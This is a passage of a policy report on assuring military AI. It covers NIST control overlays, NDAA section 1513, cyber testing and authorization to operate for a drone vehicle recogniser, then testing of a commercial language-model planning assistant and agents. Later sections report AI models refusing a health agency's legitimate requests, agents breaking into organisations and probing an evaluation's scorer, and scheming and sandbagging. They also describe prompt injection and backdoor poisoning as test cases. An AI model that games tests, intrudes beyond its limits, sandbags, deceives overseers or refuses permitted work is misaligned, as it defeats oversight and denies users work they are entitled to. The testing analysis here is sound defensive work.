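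- Monitoring staff watch for "chaff", meaning junk inputs that someone sends to influence the output. They also watch for queries meant to make monitoring itself expensive.
- When the system retires, staff destroy the weights and test results as well as the data.

The guide is less helpful on details. Its tables mostly give the names and numbers of controls, including all 33 subdivisions of one entry on security engineering principles. A drone programme would have to work out what "minimized sharing" means for a vehicle recogniser. The list also includes privacy notices and consent, which matter for some AI systems but have little relevance to images of tanks. DoD acknowledges that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to which security criteria are sufficient.

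### NIST's control overlays

The numbered controls in the guide match those in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. NIST is writing *overlays*, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system. Its most recent text is an annotated outline for predictive AI, a category that includes models like the recogniser. In it, NIST (2026) takes ordinary controls and explains what they should cover when a model is involved:

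| Ordinary control | What the outline adds | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Give each user the least access the job needs | Training pipelines and monitoring programs have their own accounts, which they don't share | The program that resizes images can't write to the weights folder |
| Analyse the impact of a change | Minor configuration changes can alter a model's behaviour significantly | A new version of an image library triggers a recall test |
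| Scan for weaknesses | Scan again after significant changes to the model or pipeline | Overnight retraining triggers a scan |
| Set quality metrics | Include resistance to known attacks, and don't deploy a model that falls short | The force sets a minimum recall for disguised vehicles |
| Stop data leaving the system | Prevent ordinary use from leaking the model or its training data | The test server limits queries |

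The impact analysis is probably the most valuable of these for the drone. A library update that rounds colours differently changes every image the recogniser receives, but an ordinary security team might treat it as routine maintenance.

Most of the entries extend existing controls, though NIST has asked whether the catalogue needs new ones. The outline's two examples are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants, and neither involves an enemy capturing the device. The outline also assumes that a security failure would do only moderate harm and that the organisation already has the standard controls for that level. A military drone may need a stricter starting point, and NIST intends to revisit the assumption.

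NIST planned to publish the first drafts for comment by June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. As of early December 2026, the project page listed nothing newer than the January outline. The page is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because a September executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so a search for the drafts may need both terms. A companion document, NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is also a preliminary draft and arranges AI security by the outcomes an organisation wants.

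### Section 1513 and the route into contracts

NIST's drafts and the Pentagon's guide bind a supplier only if a contract refers to them. Congress set out to change that in section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of physical and cyber security standards for the AI the department acquires.

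The coverage includes source code, model weights, training methods, the data used in development and the software that evaluates a system's trustworthiness. If an intruder changed the scoring program used by the drone's testers, that would count as a security matter, just as a change to the weights would.

Congress required the framework to address risks from insiders, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering by an adversary, and the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data. The framework must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, should give protection similar to what national security systems receive.

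To bind contractors, the Secretary must amend the department's supplement to federal purchasing rules or take similar action. The requirements would apply to firms that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the department. The company that provides the recogniser's image source C has an agreement only with the developer, so it probably falls outside this definition even though the requirements cover its images. The developer would have to pass the requirements on to it.

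As far as feasible, the framework should extend existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how well defence contractors protect sensitive information on their networks. A firm could do well under the current CMMC and still deliver a poisoned model, because the scheme covers the firm's networks rather than its products. An AI extension would need to check signing keys, training accounts and labels.

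The planned route is now uncertain. The department has suspended the next phase of CMMC, due on 10 November 2026, while a task force reviews the programme, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). The first phase, in which firms assess themselves, continues. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that contractors' comments should inform the changes.

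The department does not appear to have published the section 1513 framework by early December 2026, though it may have circulated a draft privately. *CMMC For AI?* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) points out that the section requires a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026 but sets no deadline for the framework. CMMC grew out of a provision in the fiscal 2020 act and took years to reach contracts.

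Congress added two related duties in the same act. Whereas section 1513 concerns the AI the department buys, section 1512 calls for a security policy covering all AI used within the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by other states, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025).

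A Senate bill would go further for the largest suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), they would have to report how they prevent anyone from stealing or tampering with model weights, and notify the department within 72 hours of an acute national security risk. The bill would cover firms that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and either spend heavily on AI research or use a model from a firm that does. It is not law, and the drone's developer is probably too small to be covered.

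For now, the drone's programme office has to write its own security terms. It could borrow from a clause for language-model systems that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, issued in September 2026. As Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains, the clause requires suppliers to give notice of model changes and incidents, and to pass certain duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. Similar terms would apply to the company behind source C.

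### The cost to small suppliers

Security requirements burden small firms most because much of the cost is fixed. In a hypothetical case where accounts, logging and secure key storage cost $200,000 a year, they would take 10% of the revenue of a firm that earns $2 million but 0.02% of one that earns $1 billion. No public estimate seems to exist for AI controls in particular, but firms were already struggling with the existing standards, and Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that their difficulties were part of the reason for the CMMC suspension. If a force drives small firms away, it may lose, for example, the only company that makes good winter images.

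The usual reply is to scale the controls to the risk. Under section 1513, requirements should be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do, and narrowly tailored to what each contractor handles. A firm that only labels images needs individual accounts, signed label files and some vetting of staff, but it doesn't need to encrypt the model's weights or guard the key used to sign them, because it never handles the weights.

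Controls should scale with what a supplier could change without anyone noticing, rather than with the size of the firm. Three people in a small labelling company could mislabel enough images to plant a backdoor. Some small firms therefore need strict controls, and the objection about cost still applies to them.

The DoD guide also seems to allow less scaling than the statute. It requires the department to hold suppliers to the same security standards as the organisation that uses the AI system. A programme manager who applied this literally would ask a labelling company to meet the standards of a military network. Section 1513 also requires the Secretary to weigh slower development against the benefit of security, so programme managers could use tailoring to drop controls they find inconvenient.

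The smallest firms may do better to work on the government's computers. The guide allows a model to inherit controls from the system that hosts it. The labelling company could log in to a secure government workspace, where the accounts, logs and signatures already exist, and would pay for little more than training. The government would bear the cost of the workspace and would have to guard it well, because one intruder could reach every supplier's labels.

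## Cyber testing and permission to operate

Security controls make it harder for an intruder to reach or change the recogniser, but they don't show whether the drone's crew can still find enemy vehicles after an attack succeeds. To find that out, testers have to attack the system while a crew is using it and count the vehicles the crew finds.

Checking controls is easier because an assessor can compare a list with the system's settings and documents. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief on how the US government approves software, describes how this can become "compliance theater", in which assessors complete checklists without identifying the security risks or understanding what they mean for the mission. For example, an assessor might confirm that the drone's ground station records every failed login but never ask what the crew would do if the alerts stopped.

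Controls are still necessary because a mission test covers only the attacks that testers try, while a rule such as limiting each account's access can block attacks that nobody thought of.

### How Australia assesses cyber-worthiness

A cyber-worthiness assessment starts with what the system has to achieve. Engineers identify the threats, weaknesses and risks that could affect those goals, add controls, and test the result. No full Australian Defence procedure with pass marks appears to be public.

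*Cyber Security*, a chapter of the Defence Aviation Safety Authority's (DASA) design requirements for aircraft, recommends that designers describe the security environment, trace the paths an attacker could take, and assess how each attack would affect safety. They then judge how serious a threat would have to be to get past the existing protections, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. DASA only recommends these requirements while Defence's wider cyber strategy matures. A team applying these steps to the drone would also have to assess effects on the mission.

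*Toward a framework for assessing the cyber-worthiness of complex mission critical systems* (2019) proposes using SysML, a graphical language for modelling systems, to diagram the paths an attacker could take and present the risks and protections clearly. For the drone, a diagram might lead from a stolen password to the maintenance laptop, then the stored model, and finally a missed convoy. Flinders University lists the paper as externally published, so the researchers may have done the work elsewhere.

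The framework builds on safety engineering, but its users can't treat failures as independent, because an attacker who has learned to jam one radio link will probably try to jam the spare on the same flight.

Even a well-designed system needs people to defend it during operations. In this work, called *mission assurance*, defenders assume that an attacker has already compromised some systems and concentrate on keeping the mission going. The case for treating it separately from design is that engineers design the drone before anyone knows which missions it will fly. Before an important flight, for example, defenders might reserve a spare radio link and assign someone to watch the ground station's network. Coyle's broader definition of cyber-worthiness would cover both design and mission assurance, but the force still needs to make someone responsible for each.

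### What the American manuals require

The Department of War's Manual 5000.103, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), took effect on 25 February 2026. It applies to all the department's systems, including prototypes, and to equipment already in service when its software, its mission or the threats it faces change. Teams independent of the developers must do the testing, and they may not skip a component because they know it will fail. Otherwise, a programme could leave out a drone's weakest part and report a successful test.

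According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, the third version of the manual's companion guidebook came out in June 2025, while the manual was still in draft. Programmes should therefore follow the manual where the two differ.

The department's 2024 manual on operational testing, Manual 5000.101, adds attacks on the AI itself in its clause on *live-fire testing*. This traditionally meant shooting at equipment to see whether it survived, but now includes cyber attack. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) sets out the general procedures. For AI, the department requires testers to include four named techniques and to consider attacks on the data, the model and the sensors.

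| Technique | What the attacker does | Possible test on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulates data used to train, validate or test the model | Poison a copy of the training data and see whether the developer's checks stop the resulting model |
| Interrogation | Queries the model to learn about it | Submit chosen images and record what the answers reveal about its weaknesses |
| Evasion | Deceives the model into giving a wrong result | Disguise vehicles while the crew is also dealing with a network fault |
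| Extraction | Copies the model through its answers | Give a team the permitted number of queries and measure how well its copy predicts the recogniser's alerts |

The Department of Defense defines "extraction" (last row) in the manual's glossary as retrieving information or features from data using AI techniques, a definition that could cover ordinary image processing. The drone's test plan should therefore specify that extraction means copying the model.

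The 2026 manual also lists AI risks, including poisoning and model extraction, but doesn't name evasion. A team that worked only from that list might not test the system on disguised vehicles. Neither manual sets a limit on how much performance a system may lose under attack, so each programme has to choose its own.

### Preparing and running the attack

The first step is to map how the mission depends on the recogniser. For this, the Department of War requires a *mission-based cyber risk assessment*, which includes a wargame with operators, design engineers and people representing attackers and defenders. The drone's crew might explain that they rarely search by eye while the recogniser is running. A frozen alert display would then be as serious as a damaged model, even though the display contains no AI.

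Next, the testers and the system's owner use current intelligence to identify the enemy's most likely and most dangerous actions, and they agree on a list of what the testers may and may not attack. For example, the testers might be allowed to attack the ground station but not the flight controls of an airborne drone. They can try riskier attacks on a *cyber range*, an isolated network built for testing.

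The testers then look for weaknesses with the people who maintain and defend the system. This saves time, because a technician may already know which laptop runs old software. The testers also check for existing intrusions and measure normal performance, since they can't calculate a loss of performance without a baseline. The developer fixes what it can, and the testers check that the fixes work and create no new weaknesses.

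Next, an independent team simulates enemy cyberattacks while an ordinary crew flies a mission. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires cyber tests during operational testing to include representative users and a realistic environment. The network's usual defenders should also take part, because a test without them can't measure how quickly they respond.

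The attackers in a test may fail to break in during the time available, so a *white card* lets them start from inside the system. The test report has to disclose this, because the result then shows how well the system copes with an intruder but not how likely an intruder is to get in.

### A compliant drone that fails its mission

Suppose crews normally find 85% of enemy vehicles with the recogniser and 50% by eye. The force sets two pass marks for a two-hour flight under attack. The crew must find at least 75% of the vehicles, and the recogniser must be working again within 15 minutes of failing.

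The drone meets every control on the programme's list. Two people approved and signed the model package, the drone verifies the package when loading it, and every account has limited access. A white card gives the attackers a maintenance technician's account, which they use to damage the stored model and restart the recogniser's processor. The signature no longer matches, so the drone does not load the model, as the control requires.

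The alerts stop, so the crew assumes there are no vehicles below. After 20 minutes someone notices the fault, and the crew searches by eye for another 40 minutes while the ground station sends a new copy over a slow radio link.

| Part of the flight | Minutes | Vehicles found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 30 | 85% |
| Alerts stopped, crew unaware | 20 | 10% |
| Crew searching by eye | 40 | 50% |
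| Recogniser working again | 30 | 85% |

If the vehicles are spread evenly along the route, the share found over the whole flight is

(30 × 85 + 20 × 10 + 40 × 50 + 30 × 85) / 120 ≈ 61%.

The drone fails both marks because recovery took 60 minutes. An alarm that cut the time to notice the fault to 2 minutes would raise the result to 72%. A protected spare copy on the drone that cut the reloading time to 10 minutes would raise it to 70%. Both changes together would raise the result to 81% and cut recovery to 12 minutes, passing both marks.

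The timing of the attack also affects the result. If the attack came ten minutes before the end of the flight and the recogniser never recovered, the crew would still find 79% of the vehicles overall, so a programme that used only the 75% mark would pass the drone. The attackers should therefore choose when to strike, as a real enemy would.

The recovery test is useful for software failures and poor networks as well as targeted attacks, because an alarm and a spare copy help whether an enemy or a faulty memory chip damaged the model. This answers the objection that most crews will never face a targeted attack, since Carroll notes that military units are far more likely to suffer from such failures and poor networks. The Department of War also includes system faults in its definition of a cyberspace event, perhaps for the same reason.

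### What an authorization to operate covers

In an authorization to operate, a named official accepts the risk of running a system. Carroll explains that the authorization applies to the system together with the people and procedures involved in using it for a specific mission, so the same software generally needs another authorization for a different mission. It can last up to three years, but an official may allow only one year if the programme has no funding to maintain security after that.

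Programmes choose their security controls from the NIST catalogue, which has more than 1,000. Most military systems need several hundred, but officials disagree about which are essential and rarely publish their priorities. The drone's developer could therefore spend months on controls that matter little to the official who grants permission to operate.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, found that some programmes' authorization packages don't accurately reflect how the programmes operate. The drone's package, for example, might describe a laptop kept in a locked room when the squadron takes it into the field.

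Manual 5000.103 requires cyber testing before every authorization decision, and the programme manager must give the official all current results. But the Department of War also requires a system to have any authorization it needs before the final readiness review for operational testing. The official may therefore authorize a system before anyone has seen an ordinary crew complete a mission under attack. For the drone, the official could limit the first authorization to operational testing and make a new decision after the results are available.

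### Does authorization take 12 to 18 months?

*FedRAMP ATO timeline*, published by the vendor Precision Federal, says authorization takes 12 to 18 months in practice. But that figure is for FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, not for military equipment.

Official American data can't confirm the range for defence. Carroll searched public and internal government records and found no benchmark for the whole process or for any stage of it. The available estimates also use different start and end points. Suppose the drone's developer wins its contract in January, gets clear security requirements in June, submits a complete package in December, and receives approval the following March. The programme manager would count 14 months, the developer nine and the authorizing official three.

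Some cases do take that long or longer. Carroll cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, which found timelines of up to 36 months. More than half of the projects had delays in getting credentials or access to official portals. The survey covers one firm's clients, so it doesn't show what is typical.

Civilian figures are older. 18F, a software team at the General Services Administration, reported in *Taking the ATO process from 6 months to 30 days* (2018) that authorization in its division took more than six months for every system before a reform cut it to under a month. Federal News Network put the earlier range at six to 18 months.

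Australia's appears to be the only defence department with a public official average for authorisation time. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) reports that Defence took an average of 285 days, about nine months, to process authorisations between September 2020 and September 2021. Some systems may well have taken more than a year, but the average doesn't support 12 to 18 months as the normal duration. The drone's programme office could plan for a year or more as a precaution, but shouldn't present that as an official estimate.

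Delaying authorization also carries risks. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of software problems while fixes waited for authorization. This is one person's account, and Carroll cites no investigation that confirms it.

### Replacing the expiry date with monitoring

Under *continuous authorization*, an official approves both a system and the way its team monitors and updates it. The system keeps its permission as long as the monitoring shows acceptable risk. Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, argued for this approach because an ordinary authorization is "a snapshot in time", while software changes with every patch.

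Monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014, but Carroll finds that programmes rarely achieve it and that officials still mostly wait until a system's authorization expires to review it again. Programmes that claim approval in a day had generally already built automated checks and a working relationship with an official. A new supplier, like the drone's developer, might spend most of its time finding the right official and learning what that person wants, and faster monitoring wouldn't shorten that work.

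For the recogniser, the monitoring would also have to cover the model, because a scanner that looks for missing security patches wouldn't detect a backdoor created by last night's retraining. The official should therefore require certain tests before each release and withdraw permission if the developer skips them. This would also avoid an argument about whether a new model needs a new authorization decision, and therefore a new cyber test.

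### Reusing another service's authorization

*Reciprocity* means that one organisation accepts another's security assessment instead of repeating it. If the Air Force has authorised the drone, the Army could reuse much of the evidence. Reciprocity often fails in practice. In 2019, the Department of Defense's *Primary Recommendation B3*, from a study of military software, said that services rarely accepted components that another programme had permission to use.

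Carroll gives three reasons. Officials want different controls and documents even for similar systems. Programmes have trouble finding and reading existing assessments and working out which parts apply to their own use. Officials also have little incentive to rely on someone else's judgement, because they are held responsible for a breach but not for a delay. In her hypothetical example of an AI drone swarm, the Army declines the Air Force's assessment and the programme manager builds a new package. Using raw intelligence data would also require authorization from the intelligence agencies.

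She proposes presuming that an existing authorization is adequate for certain classes of system, backed by published critical controls and continuous attacks from automated AI red teams. She would exclude the most sensitive systems, such as nuclear command and control. This would let other services adopt the drone quickly, but any mistake in the first assessment would carry over to them. The Army could safely reuse signature checks and attack results for the same model package, but it could not safely reuse a recovery time measured with Air Force technicians and a faster radio link.

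Reuse between countries also raises a legal problem. Australian safety law requires Defence to eliminate risks, or else minimise them, as far as reasonably practicable, so Defence may still need to do more about a risk that a foreign official accepted. DASA also said in about 2021 that applicants couldn't rely on American military certifications to meet its cyber requirements for aircraft, because it lacked enough information about how the US services assessed the risk. It could use British assessments after checking differences in the aircraft's configuration, role and environment.

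### What auditors found in Australia

Requiring authorisation for every system doesn't ensure that every system has it. ANAO judged Australian Defence's arrangements "partly effective". By June 2024, Defence had registered only 5% of its information systems in the database it uses to manage authorisations. In August, 47% of the registered systems were listed as "Expired" or "No accreditation". If the database changed little between those dates, fewer than 3% of all Defence systems had a current authorisation on record. Others may have had valid authorisations recorded elsewhere, but Defence couldn't establish that from the database.

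The auditors also examined five systems in detail and found that Defence had not followed the required process for any of them. Security assessors had not received mandatory documents for any of the five, and Defence couldn't show that anyone had checked whether the controls were in place. Colleagues who reviewed the assessments did not notice the missing documents or the errors in the risk assessments.

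Some of the causes were organisational. A framework meant to make authorisation consistent had been in draft since December 2015, and Army, Navy and Air Force instructions allowed exemptions that the central rules didn't. Senior leaders also received a more optimistic picture than other internal documents supported. In 2019 the defence minister asked for figures on reducing the number of unapproved systems, but Defence didn't provide them.

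The audit covered information systems in general and checked whether Defence followed its process, not whether the systems could survive an attack. A system's authorisation status therefore doesn't establish whether it is secure or would pass a mission test. Defence agreed to all eight of ANAO's recommendations, which include better training, more complete data and more accurate reporting to ministers. Until those changes are in place, an Australian team connecting the drone to a Defence network should ask to see that network's current authorisation, since it could be missing from the database because nobody registered it or because nobody approved it.

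## Assuring general-purpose models and agents from commercial developers

Suppose the force also buys a planning assistant that reads about 40 intelligence reports each morning and writes a one-page summary. Planners use the summary to decide where the drone should search. The assistant runs on a commercial large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. The force did not choose the model's training data, and the developer sells the same model to banks and schools.

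### What the force can't know about the model

The recogniser's data card listed four sources for 120,000 images, but a force is unlikely to get anything comparable for a leading language model. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Commercial developers generally disclose little about what the collection contains, so auditors can't search it for gaps or planted documents. A large collection doesn't prevent backdoors, since 250 documents were enough to plant a simple one in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

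Under Pentagon contract guidance that MeriTalk reported in October 2026, officials may seek information about a model's training, evaluations and safeguards, depending on the intended use and risk. The guidance carries out an order on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, so it isn't designed to find poisoning. It also gives contractors 15 business days to answer a written complaint about an output, which is far too slow to help a planner whose summary includes a convoy that doesn't exist.

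The recogniser has one task, but people can ask a language model to do almost anything, and doing well on one task is poor evidence that it will do well on another. War on the Rocks cites a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Summarising supplied reports is a different task, so the assistant may do much better or fail in other ways.

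The same 40 reports can produce two different summaries, because the software usually picks each word partly at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. The supplier may also replace the model every few months.

### Which earlier checks still work

| Check | Can the force do it for the assistant? |
|---|---|
| Performance test on private data | Yes, if it writes new test items and keeps them from the supplier |
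| Mission test with users, including cyber attack | Yes |
| Limits on accounts and access to files | Yes, on its own network |
| Audit of fine-tuning data | Yes, if the force supplied the data |
| Hash and signature of the model | Only if the supplier hands over the weights |
| Attacks designed with access to the weights | Only if the supplier cooperates or has published the weights |
| Review of training methods and known failures | Only through the supplier's answers, which the force can rarely verify |
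| Inspection of the pretraining data | No, in practice |
| Repeating the training to confirm what went into the model | No, because of the cost |
| Coverage of every possible use | No, though testers can cover one defined task fairly well |

How well a military can assure a commercial model depends heavily on where the model runs. If it runs on the supplier's computers, the military has to take the supplier's word for which version answered each request.

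### A test plan for the planning assistant

The Pentagon's operational test manual doesn't apply to generative AI, so the programme office has to write its own procedure. The office should start by defining the task, because "help the planners" is too vague to test. A testable task might be to summarise up to 40 English reports and include every warning of an air-defence threat on the drone's routes, with its source, date and stated level of confidence. Omitting a warning, inventing one, or changing "possible" to "confirmed" would count as an error. The approval would not cover recommending a route.

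Testers should also count a refusal as an error. In 2025, a commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. A planning assistant might refuse to process a report on chemical weapons, so the test should include such reports.

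Next, analysts write private test items, say 200 packets of fictional reports with one essential warning in each. Fiction is safer than old reports about public events, whose outcomes may be in the model's pretraining data. To prevent leaks, the force should run the items on its own computers, or at least forbid the supplier to keep them.

Testers should run each packet several times. Suppose the assistant always includes the warning for 180 packets but only half the time for the other 20. A single run would show about 10 misses, for a score of 95%, and a second run would show about 10 again, though not all in the same packets. Ten runs of each packet would identify almost all of the 20 difficult ones. The testers might then notice that the warnings in these packets were all in tables, and the developer could fix the problem by changing how the software converts tables to text.

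The test has to cover the whole system. If the search software finds only 36 of the 40 reports, even a perfect model can't mention a warning in the other four. Planners should also take part, working with and without the assistant. To measure automation bias, testers should count how many warnings the planners still find when the summary omits them.

Some reports quote material that the enemy wrote, such as captured documents or social media posts. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides text in such material so that the model treats it as an instruction. Testers can give the assistant 100 packets twice, once clean and once with a planted instruction to leave out the warning. If the warning appears in 95 summaries of the clean packets and 80 of the altered ones, the attack has reduced the rate by 15 percentage points. The planted text needn't look like a command, and a line stating that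 the report "has been superseded" might work better. As with disguised vehicles, attackers should get time to adapt their wording to whatever defence the developer adds.

The developer probably can't block every prompt injection, so the force should limit what a successful one can do. An assistant that can only read one folder and write one page can still produce a misleading summary, but it can't email the reports in that folder to anyone. Linking each sentence of the summary to its source paragraph makes invented claims easier to catch, although it doesn't reveal omissions.

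Finally, the programme office fixes the version of the model and the parts around it, including the standing instructions, settings and search software, as with the recogniser's signed package. If the supplier hosts the model, testers should rerun private items regularly to catch unannounced updates. Suppose an update raises the share of missed warnings from 5% to 10%. On 50 packets, the expected number of misses rises from 2.5 to 5, which could be chance. On all 200, it rises from 10 to 20, which is much harder to dismiss as chance.

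A fixed version is compatible with the Pentagon's aim of deploying new models within 30 days of release only if the force can repeat its tests in days.

### The request for an evaluation harness

On 11 March 2026, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for a way to do that. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, ran the request under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. It wanted benchmarks written for government work and an *evaluation harness*, which is software that connects to any supplier's model, runs tests on it and scores the results.

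According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), the harness had to run on unclassified systems, classified clouds and computers with no outside connection. It also had to simulate failing networks and launch automated attacks. ExecutiveGov adds that the benchmarks should resist gaming and use open models to set a fair baseline. Peck reports that evaluators would also have to find out whether people and AI together did better than either alone.

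With such a harness, the programme office could run its 200 packets on a new model overnight. It would still need analysts to write the packets and decide which warnings matter. The automated attacks would help with known weaknesses, but a stored set of malicious prompts, like a stored set of vehicle disguises, would not cover new ones.

Responses were due on 24 March. No award, product or test result appears to be public as of late November 2026, though the government may have chosen a supplier without announcing it. War on the Rocks complained in August that the Pentagon was still relying on benchmarks provided by vendors.

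In July, NIST announced an evaluation platform with exclusive test data for selected subjects (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). However, a general test cannot replace packets about air-defence threats. In its June memorandum NSPM-11, the White House also called for an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress funds it.

### When the assistant becomes an agent

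The assistant becomes an agent if the developer lets it choose which databases to search, remember earlier days and send search requests to the drone's crew. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing methods could fulfil a promise like that. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that these rely on eight assumptions about the system under test, which they sorted into four groups, but agents weaken all eight.

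| Group | What testers assume | How the planning agent could break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can define the possible inputs, actions and connections well enough to sample them | It consults a database that nobody included in the test |
| Stability | The system behaves repeatably, keeps its objectives and stays the same after the test | Its memory of last week's reports changes how it reads today's |
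| Composability | Parts that work separately also work together | It and a logistics agent each produce a sound plan, but both plans need the same drone |
| Supervisability | A person can follow what it is doing and step in | It sends 30 requests before the planner has read the first |

Errors can also accumulate across steps. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes only about 67% of 20-step tasks correctly (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67) if any mistake spoils the result. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, but in practice a bad output from one step becomes the input to the next. Testers therefore need to examine the whole sequence of actions, which Richard and colleagues call a *trajectory*, as well as the final answer.

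According to the paper, the problem lies in the argument from test results to claims about the fielded system. A test report can be accurate and satisfy every rule without supporting the conclusion that the agent will behave in service as it did in testing. Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods can't support broad claims such as "the planning agent is reliable".

They think testers could still support narrower claims if the methods for doing so mature. For example, testers might show that the agent works for one region and three named databases, that it reaches its answers by acceptable steps, and that its results vary between runs by no more than a stated amount. Software outside the model could also enforce rules while the agent runs, such as blocking any request to the crew that a planner hasn't approved. Each restriction removes some of the flexibility that made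 an agent attractive, which may disappoint a programme manager.

The paper reviews testing practices and draws on expert interviews, so it doesn't show how often real agents fail. It also doesn't settle how to test human supervision, which requires experiments with people. This gap is serious because the usual answer to doubts about military agents is that a human remains in charge.

### Models that recognise a test

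All of these tests assume that the model doesn't behave differently because someone is testing it. But a language model may be able to tell from the text it receives that it is being tested. For example, 200 packets that all describe invented countries and contain exactly one dramatic warning differ noticeably from routine work.

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) covers *scheming*, the most worrying version of this problem. Pistillo and Stix write for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour. They define scheming as a model's pursuit of goals its developers or users didn't intend while hiding its real objectives or abilities. One form is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They think scheming by current models is probably not an imminent danger, but expect the risk to grow as models become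 more capable and are given more autonomy.

Its proposals would make two of the Pentagon's existing principles testable. For reliability, evaluators would look for eight behaviours, including sabotage, lying, sandbagging and secretly gaining access to restricted tools. For governability, the ability to disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves, they would also attack the controls around the model. For the planning agent, this could mean assuming that the model will try to send a request without approval and checking whether the approval software stops it.

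Pistillo and Stix want these tests run first in controlled developmental testing and then in realistic operational testing, starting with unclassified information and few permissions. A model that showed any worrying behaviour would return to the earlier stage. Agencies would record the results they expect before testing and compare them with the actual results. Until new guidance exists, the Pentagon could require suppliers to pass these tests before moving from a prototype agreement to production.

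Apollo does this kind of evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the government requiring more of it. The memo does acknowledge that the tests, like a background check, can turn up reasons to distrust a model but can't prove that it is reliable.

Evidence from 2026 makes the concern less theoretical. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. It reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This suggests that they were taking the scoring into account, though it doesn't show that they would have behaved differently outside a test. Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, so test ranges need containment.

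For the planning assistant, testers can hide test packets among ordinary traffic and compare how it behaves on them with how it behaves in obvious tests. A large difference would be a reason to withhold approval, but a small one is weaker evidence, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested in both cases or in neither.

### Should commercial models help choose targets?

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that military AI may need to be kept separate from commercial foundation models, its term for general-purpose models that others build on. The paper focuses on intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where mistakes can kill civilians. It sees a security risk because a commercial model brings its weaknesses into every military system that connects to it, including any weaknesses that entered through training data the force can't inspect. It also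 sees a proliferation risk because commercial models contain personal data that could help with surveillance and targeting, and adversaries can obtain the models too.

War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran.

The reply is that a force doesn't have to use a commercial model as supplied. NSPM-11 calls for technologies "optimized for their intended use" and allows agencies to customise commercial ones. A force can fine-tune a model on its own data, run it on an isolated network, restrict it to one task and test it privately. On this view, the undisclosed pretraining data matters less, because officials judge the model by what it does under those limits. The narrower claims that Richard and colleagues consider recoverable partly support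 this reply.

The case for a bounded model is stronger for some tasks than others. The planning assistant's summary links to the original reports, and planners have time to read them, so a bounded model seems defensible there. It is harder to defend for choosing targets, because the facts are often uncertain, an error may be irreversible, and at 1,000 targets a day few people could check each one carefully. Private tests could also miss a backdoor.

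Testing doesn't address the proliferation argument, because an adversary can buy or copy a capable commercial model whether or not the Pentagon tests its own version. Keeping commercial models out of American targeting wouldn't prevent that either, so the better response is probably to keep personal data out of training sets.

### Who controls a model after the force buys it?

Even a well-tested model is of little use if the supplier can withdraw it. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has made this a legal question. The Pentagon has used special versions of Claude for national security work since March 2025, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, it told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two bans.

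Anthropic defended the limits partly on technical grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that training and testing had not shown Claude to be safe for either use, and the company believed that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Anthropic also defended the limits on principle, because it considered them essential to its purpose as a company. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

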